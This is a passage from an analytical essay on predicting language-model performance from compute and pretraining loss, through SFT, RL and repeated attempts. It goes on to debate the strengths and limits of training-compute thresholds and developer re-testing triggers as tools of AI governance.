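In a separate analysis based on model size and release date, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the start and end of their data.

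Training a model of that size on 13 trillion tokens takes about 10^24 FLOP, so the 94% is hard to reconcile with the 54% in the table. The two figures probably differ because the 54% comes from a fit that pools all the periods. A developer who used the 54% to plan a new model in 2026 would be far too pessimistic.

Leading closed models show a similar split between subjects. Zhang and colleagues found that GPQA scores rose with estimated compute, but scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock version of the AIME competition did not.

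Post-training accounts for much of this difference. On MMLU-Pro, base models already score close to the boundary, but on MATH Level 5 and IFEval they score well below it. A base model that has learned a fact can usually show it by picking the right answer, but doing a long calculation or following a precise instruction requires behaviour that post-training teaches. A base-model forecast is therefore most useful for tests of knowledge.

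### Why the boundary is smoother than the models below it

The upper boundary of scores can rise steadily even when individual models are hard to predict. Suppose models with some amount of pretraining compute have scores spread evenly from 20% to 60%, and models with ten times as much have scores spread evenly from 30% to 70%. The 98th percentile rises ten points, from 59.2% to 69.2%. But if we pick one model at random from each group, the one with less compute will score higher 28% of the time.

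The spread comes from data and training choices that compute doesn't measure. Near the top of each group, many developers have made good choices, so the remaining differences are smaller and compute matters more.

The best score would be a worse guide than the 98th percentile, because it tends to rise with the number of entries and a single outlier can determine it. For example, Zhang and colleagues report that Benchmaxx, a model built on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, scored 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next best model with the same base scored 8%. They did not investigate the cause, but leaked test questions or training aimed at the benchmark could produce such a result.

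Zhang and colleagues also found that base models trained with more compute often scored lower than ones trained with less, while the upper boundary of post-trained models' scores almost always rose with compute. They conclude that compute predicts the score a model could reach after post-training more reliably than it predicts a base model's own score. This may be right, but part of the contrast comes from comparing single base models with the top of a large group, which would look smoother in any case.

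The boundary estimates the performance a competitive recipe could reach, which is not usually what a developer wants to know. By design, nearly all models fall below it.

### Does the better base model stay better?

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives developers choosing among base models fairly encouraging evidence that the one with the lowest pretraining loss will still be best after post-training. Across 36 runs, an exponential function of pretraining loss fitted the models' success rates after SFT well, especially when each model had many attempts at a problem. Before RL began, the rank correlation between loss and reward was −0.92, so models with lower loss nearly always did better.

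*Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion for models of identical size. The task was to predict which of two models would do better after SFT. On common-sense reasoning, choosing the model with lower perplexity was wrong 69.4% of the time, while the best alternative measure was wrong 31.3% of the time.

These results are compatible if it matters why the loss is lower. A model whose loss is lower because it is larger or has trained for longer tends to keep its advantage after fine-tuning. The advantage may not last if the models differ in training data or objective, just as a lower loss on general text did not guarantee better results among Mayilvahanan and colleagues' base models.

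Test scores can mislead developers too. *No Second Run* (2026), by SII and Xinxu AI, describes training a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token, on 11.8 trillion tokens, or roughly 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP of pretraining. The developers stopped two pilot runs early and used them to find faults. They chose not to extrapolate scores from these runs because the data, software and training settings were all changing at once.

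During the main run they fine-tuned a series of checkpoints (saved copies of the model) on the same mixture of about 6 billion tokens of mathematics, science, code and instructions. The base scores are averages over 22 benchmarks, and the scores after SFT are averages over 13, so only the trends are comparable:

| Training steps | Base score | Score after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| *Earlier group, two passes through the SFT data* | | |
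| 123,000 | 60.96 | 65.34 |
| 159,000 | 61.41 | 66.22 |
| 180,000 | 61.31 | 65.98 |
| 210,000 | 60.76 | 66.83 |
| *Later group, one pass* | | |
| 270,000 | 65.26 | 71.86 |
| 300,000 | 64.90 | 72.49 |
| 345,000 | 65.21 | 72.93 |

Someone watching the base scores might have stopped the run at 159,000 steps, although further pretraining was still improving the model users would eventually get. The rank correlation between base scores and scores after supervised fine-tuning was 0.80 over 13 earlier checkpoints and 0.44 over 10 later ones. But the later base scores span only 1.2 points, so noise could easily reorder them, and the developers fine-tuned each checkpoint with only one random seed.

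The base model's test scores were misleading here, and training length was a much better guide to the scores after SFT. Ranking the same checkpoints by training steps gives a correlation of about 0.96 with those scores in both groups, and the last checkpoint in each group was the best. Loss normally keeps falling as a run continues, so it would probably have ranked the checkpoints well too.

More pretraining doesn't always produce a better starting point for post-training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), a checkpoint pretrained on 4.5 trillion tokens scored 36.3% on GPQA after post-training on mathematics, while one pretrained on 4.9 trillion scored 29.8%. The earlier checkpoint also beat the final one. GPQA has only a few hundred questions, so some of the gap may be noise.

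*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) found a milder version of this. With longer pretraining, the loss after SFT kept falling on conversations like those in the fine-tuning data, but levelled off or rose slightly on a different set. Chat models built from late checkpoints won about half their comparisons against the one built from the final checkpoint, so the last part of pretraining made little difference to users.

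### What the loss misses about a base model

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and some base models forget more than others as a result. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* tested ways of training towards the flatter solutions that Liu, Xie and colleagues studied, where small changes to the weights do less damage. In models of 20 to 150 million parameters, these methods reduced forgetting by up to 80%. On a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, a short extra phase of this training reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics. Flatness may therefore be worth measuring alongside pretraining loss.

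The content of the pretraining text also affects how well a model performs after post-training. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) found that SFT on long worked solutions did not make up for a lack of reasoning data in pretraining. After the same SFT, a model pretrained without reasoning data averaged 42.8% on mathematics tests, while the best model pretrained with it averaged 64.7%.

A small amount of late pretraining data can have large effects that appear only after further post-training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained six copies of a partly trained model, each on a different set of 500 million tokens, at most 1% of what the model had already seen. They then gave all six the same SFT. The copies scored within about a point of each other on following instructions, refusing requests and general capability. After identical further post-training,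 they differed widely, both with RL and with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

So a developer can't always find the difference by testing the model after SFT, let alone before it. The most direct check is to run a small version of the whole pipeline.

*No Second Run* suggests a way to summarise such trials. Its developers fine-tune each base model on increasing amounts of data from one subject and fit

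s = b + k · log₁₀(N / N₀)

where s is the score, N is the amount of fine-tuning data, N₀ is the smallest amount tested, b is the score at that amount, and k is the gain from each tenfold increase. Suppose model A has b = 50 and k = 5, and model B has b = 44 and k = 10. A leads by six points at first, but B catches up at about 16 times the initial data. To reach a score of 60, A needs 100 times the initial amount and B needs 40. A developer with little fine-tuning data should choose A, and one with plenty should choose B.

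### What reinforcement learning needs to start

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* extrapolates the reward from reinforcement learning (RL) as a straight line in the logarithm of compute, starting from a level that depends on pretraining loss. Forecasting the final score therefore requires both the pretraining loss and the planned amount of RL. The straight line can hold only over a limited range, because no model can score above 100%.

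How quickly RL helps also depends on how often the model already succeeds. A common method, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times, then raises the probability of attempts that scored above the group's average. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, there is nothing to learn from the comparison. Aphale and Liu, in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, show that when each attempt simply passes or fails, the variance of the learning signal within a group is

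p(1 − p)(g − 1) / g

where p is the pass rate and g is the number of attempts in the group. The table applies this to groups of eight:

| Pass rate | Variance of the signal | Chance that all eight attempts get the same grade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0009 | 99% |
| 1% | 0.009 | 92% |
| 10% | 0.08 | 43% |
| 50% | 0.22 | 1% |

The difference between pass rates of 0.1% and 10% is hard to see in an ordinary test score, but it greatly affects how much RL can teach a model. Hu, Liu and colleagues measured very low pass rates by repeated sampling, and such measurements could therefore help forecast which problems a model will improve on first during RL. Problems the model never solves give no direct signal, but practice on easier ones may eventually let the model solve them.

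The best model before RL may not be the best one after it. Aphale and Liu fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model for between 1 and 5.8 passes through the data, then applied RL. With more fine-tuning, the best share of problems solved within ten attempts after RL fell from 80.6% to 48.1%, averaged over three seeds. Models with higher pass rates before RL tended to do worse afterwards. Too much fine-tuning had made the models' attempts so similar that RL had little variety to select from.

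*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports the same pattern and proposes loss on held-out examples as a warning sign. With repeated passes through the SFT data, scores kept improving while this loss began to rise. Models with a higher held-out loss gained less from RL.

That loss means something different for a developer who plans to skip RL. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) describes fine-tuning models to act as agents and testing them on HotpotQA, a set of questions. In 10 of 11 runs, the held-out loss was lowest after the first pass, but the best success rate always came after the third pass or later. A model can therefore become a better agent as its held-out loss rises, even if it also becomes a worse candidate for RL.

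Forecasting which individual problems RL will fix is harder still. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) compared several RL runs that started from the same base models. The best predictor of a new run's gain on each problem was the gain in an earlier run from another family of methods. With separate samples of the base model for each run, so that the same sampling errors could not appear in both, the correlations were modest:

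| Predictor of the gain on each problem | Base model A | Base model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in one earlier run | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Best signal from the base model | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Pass rate of a larger model | 0.28 | 0.21 |

A correlation of 0.37 accounts for only about 14% of the variation. And developers most need the forecast for a new base model, which has no earlier run to use.

### More attempts at each problem

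A developer can also raise scores after training by letting the model try again. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Krajewski and colleagues extended their law for benchmark scores to cover it:

log(−log Q) = log A + α log C + β log k + δ log C · log k

Here Q is pass@k, C is training compute, and A, α, β and δ are constants estimated from the data. For fixed training compute, −log Q follows a power law in the number of attempts. With the last term, the exponent can vary with training compute, and in the data, models with more training gained more from each extra attempt.

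The two models in the earlier worked forecast, which scored 30% and 45% on one attempt, can illustrate this. Suppose −log Q is proportional to k^(−0.35) for the smaller model and k^(−0.45) for the larger (both exponents are invented):

| Attempts | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 45% |
| 10 | 58% | 75% |
| 100 | 79% | 90% |

The smaller model does better with ten attempts than the larger model does with one. But if developers scale models as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, a model trained with ten times the compute has about three times as many parameters, so ten attempts by the smaller model use about as much compute as three by the larger. The larger model reaches 61% with three attempts, so the two perform almost equally well at equal inference compute.

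Extra attempts raise the share of problems solved much more slowly than they would if every problem were equally hard. If the smaller model had a 30% chance on every problem, ten independent attempts at each would solve 97% of them. In practice, a model solves the easy problems repeatedly, so most extra attempts are wasted on problems it has already solved or has almost no chance of solving.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to HumanEval results from models with less than 6 × 10^21 FLOP of training and up to 32 attempts. On results outside those limits, the average error was 2.8 percentage points, or 7.9% of the score. This is good accuracy for a forecast based on both training and inference compute, though the result covers only one benchmark of short programs.

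Pass@k also measures whether any of the model's attempts is correct, while a user needs to know which one is. HumanEval's tests identify it, but a user with no tests would have to choose among the attempts some other way, and could succeed much less often than pass@k suggests. Long reasoning avoids this problem because the model gives one answer, but we can't assume that a curve for repeated attempts also describes long reasoning.

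### Forecasting coding agents

Most people who want working code now want an agent that can navigate a large project, edit several files and test the result. Base models usually can't do this at all, so forecasters can extrapolate little from their scores. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) looks for partial signs of the ability instead.

It uses three measures, all based on recorded attempts at software problems. One is the base model's loss on the decisive actions, in bits per byte of text. Another is a multiple-choice test about patches, the changes made to the code. The third starts the model partway through a recorded attempt and checks whether any of 32 continuations succeeds. The researchers gave three base models the same SFT and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent must fix reported problems in real software:

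| Base model | Loss on decisive actions | Patch test | Success from partway, 32 tries | SWE-bench Verified after the same SFT | Published SWE-bench Verified score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 0.149 | 33.4% | 13.1% | 28.5% | 38.8% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.100 | 34.4% | 34.6% | 53.1% | 60.5% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 0.092 | 36.2% | 46.9% | 61.2% | 69.2% |

All three measures ranked the models correctly. With only three models, a random ranking would be correct one time in six, and a general measure of ability might have ranked them correctly too.

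Predicting the scores themselves is a harder test. A straight line through the top and bottom models would put Nemotron-3-Super at 57% using the loss on decisive actions, 49% using success from partway, and 40% using the patch test. It scored 53%. The first two predictions are close enough to be promising, but they interpolate between two known results, and a forecast for a stronger model would have to extrapolate beyond them.

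The published SWE-bench Verified scores are 7 to 10 points higher than those from the shared SFT, because each developer used its own post-training and testing software. A forecaster would need to predict that difference too. In February 2026, OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well, after finding faulty tests and signs that models had seen some of the problems during training.

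## What does this mean for using training compute as a measure of capability?

Governments and developers want early warning of dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Before a training run there is no model to test, but the developer already knows roughly how much compute the run will use. The EU AI Act therefore places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26. Both thresholds rest on the assumption that training compute is a useful guide to abilities that nobody has measured yet.

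### From compute to a dangerous ability

The argument for using training compute as a measure of capability has three steps: more compute lowers the loss, a lower loss brings greater general ability, and greater general ability makes particular dangerous abilities more likely. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) says that compute is a reasonable proxy for capability because loss is predictable, but that predictability directly supports only the first step.

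Strong experimental evidence supports the step from compute to loss. Researchers have varied compute while holding the recipe fixed, and have recorded forecasts in advance that came close to the final loss of much larger runs. However, each scaling law describes only one recipe. Gopher and Chinchilla took about the same compute, but the formula predicts different losses for them.

The evidence linking loss to general ability is mostly correlations among finished models. Average test scores follow loss closely when models share their training data, but models trained on different text can have the same loss on general text and very different test scores. The correlations are therefore fairly good evidence that a developer's next model, trained in a similar way with ten times the compute, will be better overall, but weak evidence about how two developers' models compare when both took similar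 amounts of compute.

The link between general ability and a particular dangerous ability is the least understood. Ruan and colleagues found that scores on common benchmarks predicted how well models would do as agents, which suggests that abilities tend to rise together. But Lourie and colleagues found a predictable curve on only 39% of ordinary tasks, and there is no obvious reason to expect dangerous tasks to be more predictable. Much of the support for the link comes from reasoning rather than measurement. For example, a model that writes good code and can carry out a long plan has more of the skills that hacking requires. This makes it more likely that the model can hack, but it doesn't show how much compute that ability takes.

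*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes a similar chain and adds a link from capabilities to risk. Risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself, and the paper concludes that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk". The correlation with compute can weaken quickly along such a chain. Suppose the correlations for the three steps above are 0.95, 0.8 and 0.6 (invented values), and each quantity depends only on the one before it. The correlation between compute and the dangerous ability is then 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 0.46, so compute accounts for about a fifth of the variation in that ability.

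### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, would use training compute only to decide which models deserve a closer look. Models above a compute threshold would go through capability tests and risk assessments, which would determine the safeguards they need. Similarly, US environmental regulators first check whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a certain level, and carry out a thorough risk assessment only if it does.

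The main advantage of compute as a measure of capability is that a developer can estimate it before training, from the planned size of the model and the amount of data, while a capability test can't be run until there is a model to test. A regulator can therefore ask for protection against theft while the model is still being trained. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that a compute threshold could also trigger an audit before the run starts.

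Compute is also fairly easy to check. An Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so a training run of 10^25 FLOP would need at least 5,300 of them for ten weeks. A company that rents out the chips can confirm their use without seeing the training data or the model. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, so most academics and small firms would fall below a threshold at either level.

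Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was current, defended thresholds by arguing that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. GPT-5 was later an exception, since it outperformed GPT-4.5 with less training compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. This is a bigger problem for using compute to rank models than for using it to filter them, because both models would probably have exceeded a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

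### The case against

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that compute thresholds are likely to fail because the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast. Small models now often beat much larger ones. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters easily outperforms Falcon with 180 billion, and Aya 23 outperforms BLOOM despite having only 4.5% as many parameters. Among models with up to 13 billion parameters on a public leaderboard, the average of the best daily scores rose from 38.6% to 77.2% in about two years.

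These comparisons are weaker evidence against using training compute as a measure of capability than they seem, because they compare models by parameter count, while the scaling laws use compute. A small model can take a lot of compute to train if it is trained on enough text. Chinchilla, for example, beat the much larger Gopher but took slightly more compute to train.

Hooker's point that some techniques add ability with little or no training compute is harder to answer. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, give a model search tools, or let it make many attempts. Heim and Koessler accept that post-training can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20, and a factor of 20 is larger than the gap between the European and American thresholds. They reply that post-training is still unlikely to make a model as capable as one pretrained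 with orders of magnitude more compute.

Zhang and colleagues' results partly support them, since the best scores for a given amount of pretraining compute kept rising on hard mathematics but not on exam and science questions. The reply is therefore more convincing for knowledge than for skills that models can practise during reinforcement learning.

Compute spent when a model answers causes a similar problem. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, warns that this inference compute could make a model below a threshold as powerful as one above it. But he also notes that a model at GPT-4's level might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times the usual inference compute. Counting inference compute towards the threshold would make a model's legal status depend on how people use it, which a developer can't know in advance.

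The two sides also disagree about how easily developers can evade a compute threshold. Heim and Koessler consider compute hard to game, because a developer who uses less of it with the same methods gets a weaker model. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* objects that a threshold gives developers another reason to look for methods that need less compute. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Pistillo and Villalobos list four ways to get advanced capabilities while staying below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using more compute at inference. Heim and Koessler are probably right about a developer who wants the best general model, since using less compute would make the model worse. Someone who wants a single dangerous ability gives up much less by specialising a smaller model.

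Hooker also objects that no government has justified the threshold it chose. For example, the US order set a separate threshold of 10^23 for biological models. One protein model exceeded it by a factor of six without clearly posing more risk than its predecessors, while the threshold could fail to cover models with some biological ability because most of their training data was about other things. Heim and Koessler also doubt that compute thresholds suit specialised biological tools. For general models, they would set the threshold relative to the most advanced existing models, on the grounds that anything larger could have abilities nobody has seen before. They do not claim that danger begins at that threshold.

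Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with one that flags the top 5 to 10% of models each year on an index of several measures. This would keep pace with the field, but an index that includes test scores can't be calculated before a model is trained. The threshold would also flag models even in a year when all of them were harmless.

Both papers reject compute as the only indicator of risk, so their remaining disagreement is narrower than their titles suggest. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also says that training compute should not be used alone. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) still finds "a clear lack of consensus" among researchers. Some favour well-designed thresholds, some reject them, and others accept them only alongside more direct measures of risk.

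### How algorithmic progress moves the line

Better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given loss. To measure how quickly this happens, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) calculates how much the loss would fall if compute doubled, then how long better methods take to produce the same fall. Under Kaplan and colleagues' law, for instance, doubling compute lowers the loss by 3.4%. If new methods lower it by 3.4% at fixed compute, they have halved the compute needed to reach the old loss.

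The paper estimates that this halving takes about eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The table applies those rates to a model that originally took 10^25 FLOP:

| Time since the original model | Compute needed if halving takes 5 months | 8 months | 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.9 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 5.5 × 10^24 |
| 2 years | 3.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 3.0 × 10^24 |
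| 3 years | 6.8 × 10^22 | 4.4 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^24 |

Compounded over three years, the fastest and slowest rates differ by a factor of 25, so a regulator using a formula to adjust a threshold would have little idea how far to move it.

These figures are for pretraining loss and exclude the effects of post-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead uses benchmark scores to place models on a common scale of ability, then looks for newer models that match older ones with less compute. Its estimates are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

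A single rate may also be misleading. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) uses extrapolation to attribute most of the progress from 2017 to 2023 to two changes that help more at larger scale. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, and the other was Chinchilla's balance between model size and data. If this is right, small training runs have gained less from better methods than the table implies. That would favour the defenders of thresholds, who worry most about dangerous abilities becoming possible with little compute.

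Algorithmic progress is a reason to lower a compute threshold over time, but the growing number of large models is a reason to raise it, because a fixed threshold becomes less selective as more models exceed it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and that 81 will exceed 10^26. *Small models, big threats* (2026) also found a drawback to lowering the threshold. The compute needed for harmful campaigns, such as mass-producing fake content, overlaps so much with that needed for ordinary academic and business work that a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would disrupt much of that work.

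### Three uses of the same number

Some of the dispute comes from treating three uses of compute as one, although they need different evidence.

Training compute can be used to rank models by average ability only if it correlates with average scores across the models being compared. Ruan and colleagues found this correlation within model families, where general ability rose steadily with the logarithm of compute. Compute can rank models from different developers only when the gap in compute is large.

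A regulator using training compute to decide which models to test can tolerate a much weaker correlation between compute and capability. Suppose developers release 200 models in a year, ten of them have some dangerous ability, and a threshold flags 30 models, including nine of the ten. The regulator avoids 170 evaluations and misses one dangerous model. The threshold's usefulness depends on the share of dangerous models it catches and the cost of testing harmless ones, so evidence about average scores isn't enough to judge it.

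The third use is to conclude that a model below the threshold lacks a specific ability. In the same example, only one of the 170 unflagged models is dangerous, so a model picked at random from them is very probably safe. But that figure would not be good evidence that a model was safe if its developer had trained it on thousands of hacking exercises. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), one condition for thresholds to work is that the models developers can train below them "remain non-dangerous".

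An invented case shows how post-training can break that condition. Suppose a regulator sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP because base models trained with that much compute solve 20% of a set of hacking exercises. Assume that scores follow Krajewski and colleagues' law and that, as in the earlier worked forecast, ten times the compute multiplies the negative logarithm of the score by 0.663. A developer then trains a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP and applies post-training worth 5 or 20 times the compute:

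| Model | Training compute | Equivalent base-model compute | Exercises solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model at the threshold | 10^25 | 10^25 | 20% |
| Smaller base model | 3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | 14% |
| Smaller model, gain of 5 times | 3 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 22% |
| Smaller model, gain of 20 times | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^25 | 31% |

With either gain, the smaller model does better than the one that justified the threshold, though it used less than a third of the compute.

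Better data can do the same without any post-training. A regulator who had studied only the models that Krajewski and colleagues trained on C4 would have concluded that models of that size can't program, although models of the same size trained on plenty of code could.

Heim and Koessler anticipate part of this problem. They advise regulators to base thresholds on what models can do after post-training, and suggest a safety margin of about a factor of ten for future improvements. In the example, a margin of ten would lower the threshold to 10^24 FLOP, which would cover the smaller model. It would still miss a model trained with 8 × 10^23 FLOP whose improvements were equivalent to a 20-fold increase in training compute, even though that model would match a base model trained with 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes a rule that avoids the third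 use. Compute sets the minimum level of scrutiny, and other evidence, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, can only raise it.

### Deciding when to test again

Developers have used compute in a similar way in their own safety policies, to decide when a new model differs enough from the last one to need full testing. They have usually measured effective compute, which adjusts training compute for more efficient methods. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP by a method twice as efficient as the reference method has an effective compute of 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

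The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in May 2025 required a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to receive it. A model met that standard if its gains on automated tests in risky areas were equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. For a model that met neither condition, the policy stated that "no further testing is necessary", although a designated officer could still order an assessment. OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework* (2023) called for evaluations whenever effective compute doubled, and Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) aimed for them at every sixfold increase.

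The two parts of Anthropic's rule came due at similar intervals. If training compute grows fourfold a year, as Heim and Koessler report, and better methods halve the compute needed every eight months, effective compute grows about elevenfold a year and quadruples in about seven months. Anthropic used calendar time for fine-tuning because it had no precise way to measure the gains from it. Hooker criticises government thresholds for the same gap.

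A fourfold interval is short enough only if an ability can't go from undetectable to dangerous within it. On the flatter of the two invented coding curves used earlier to illustrate a break, one fourfold step raises the success rate from about 1% to 10%, and the next raises it to 35%. Careful testers would notice the ability in time on that curve, but they might not if the break were sharper.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, has no compute trigger. The company commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. If it publicly releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those in the latest report, it must also explain how the new model changes the analysis. A similar duty applies within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use could pose significant extra risks. (Anthropic has revised the policy since,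 reaching version 3.4 in July 2026.)

The February rule can include gains from post-training and inference that a compute multiple would miss. It also depends more on Anthropic's judgement, because the policy doesn't define "significantly more capable" with a number. The earlier rule was only somewhat easier for outsiders to check, since calculating effective compute required private information about training methods and test results.

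### What the International AI Safety Report says about prediction

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives little support for inferring specific abilities from compute. It says that how and why models acquire new capabilities is "often difficult to predict, even for developers" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*). It also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice.

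The evaluation gap is a problem for both sides. Hooker wants regulators to rely more on measures of performance, and Heim and Koessler want compute to trigger tests that determine the safeguards. If the tests miss an ability, a dangerous model can pass under either approach. A limit on compute itself doesn't require anyone to know which ability to test for. But it restricts harmless large models along with dangerous ones, and it does nothing about dangerous models that need little compute. Such a limit can also be hard to enforce. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns that a developer could split a training run into smaller tasks that each obey a limit on cluster size but together exceed the threshold.
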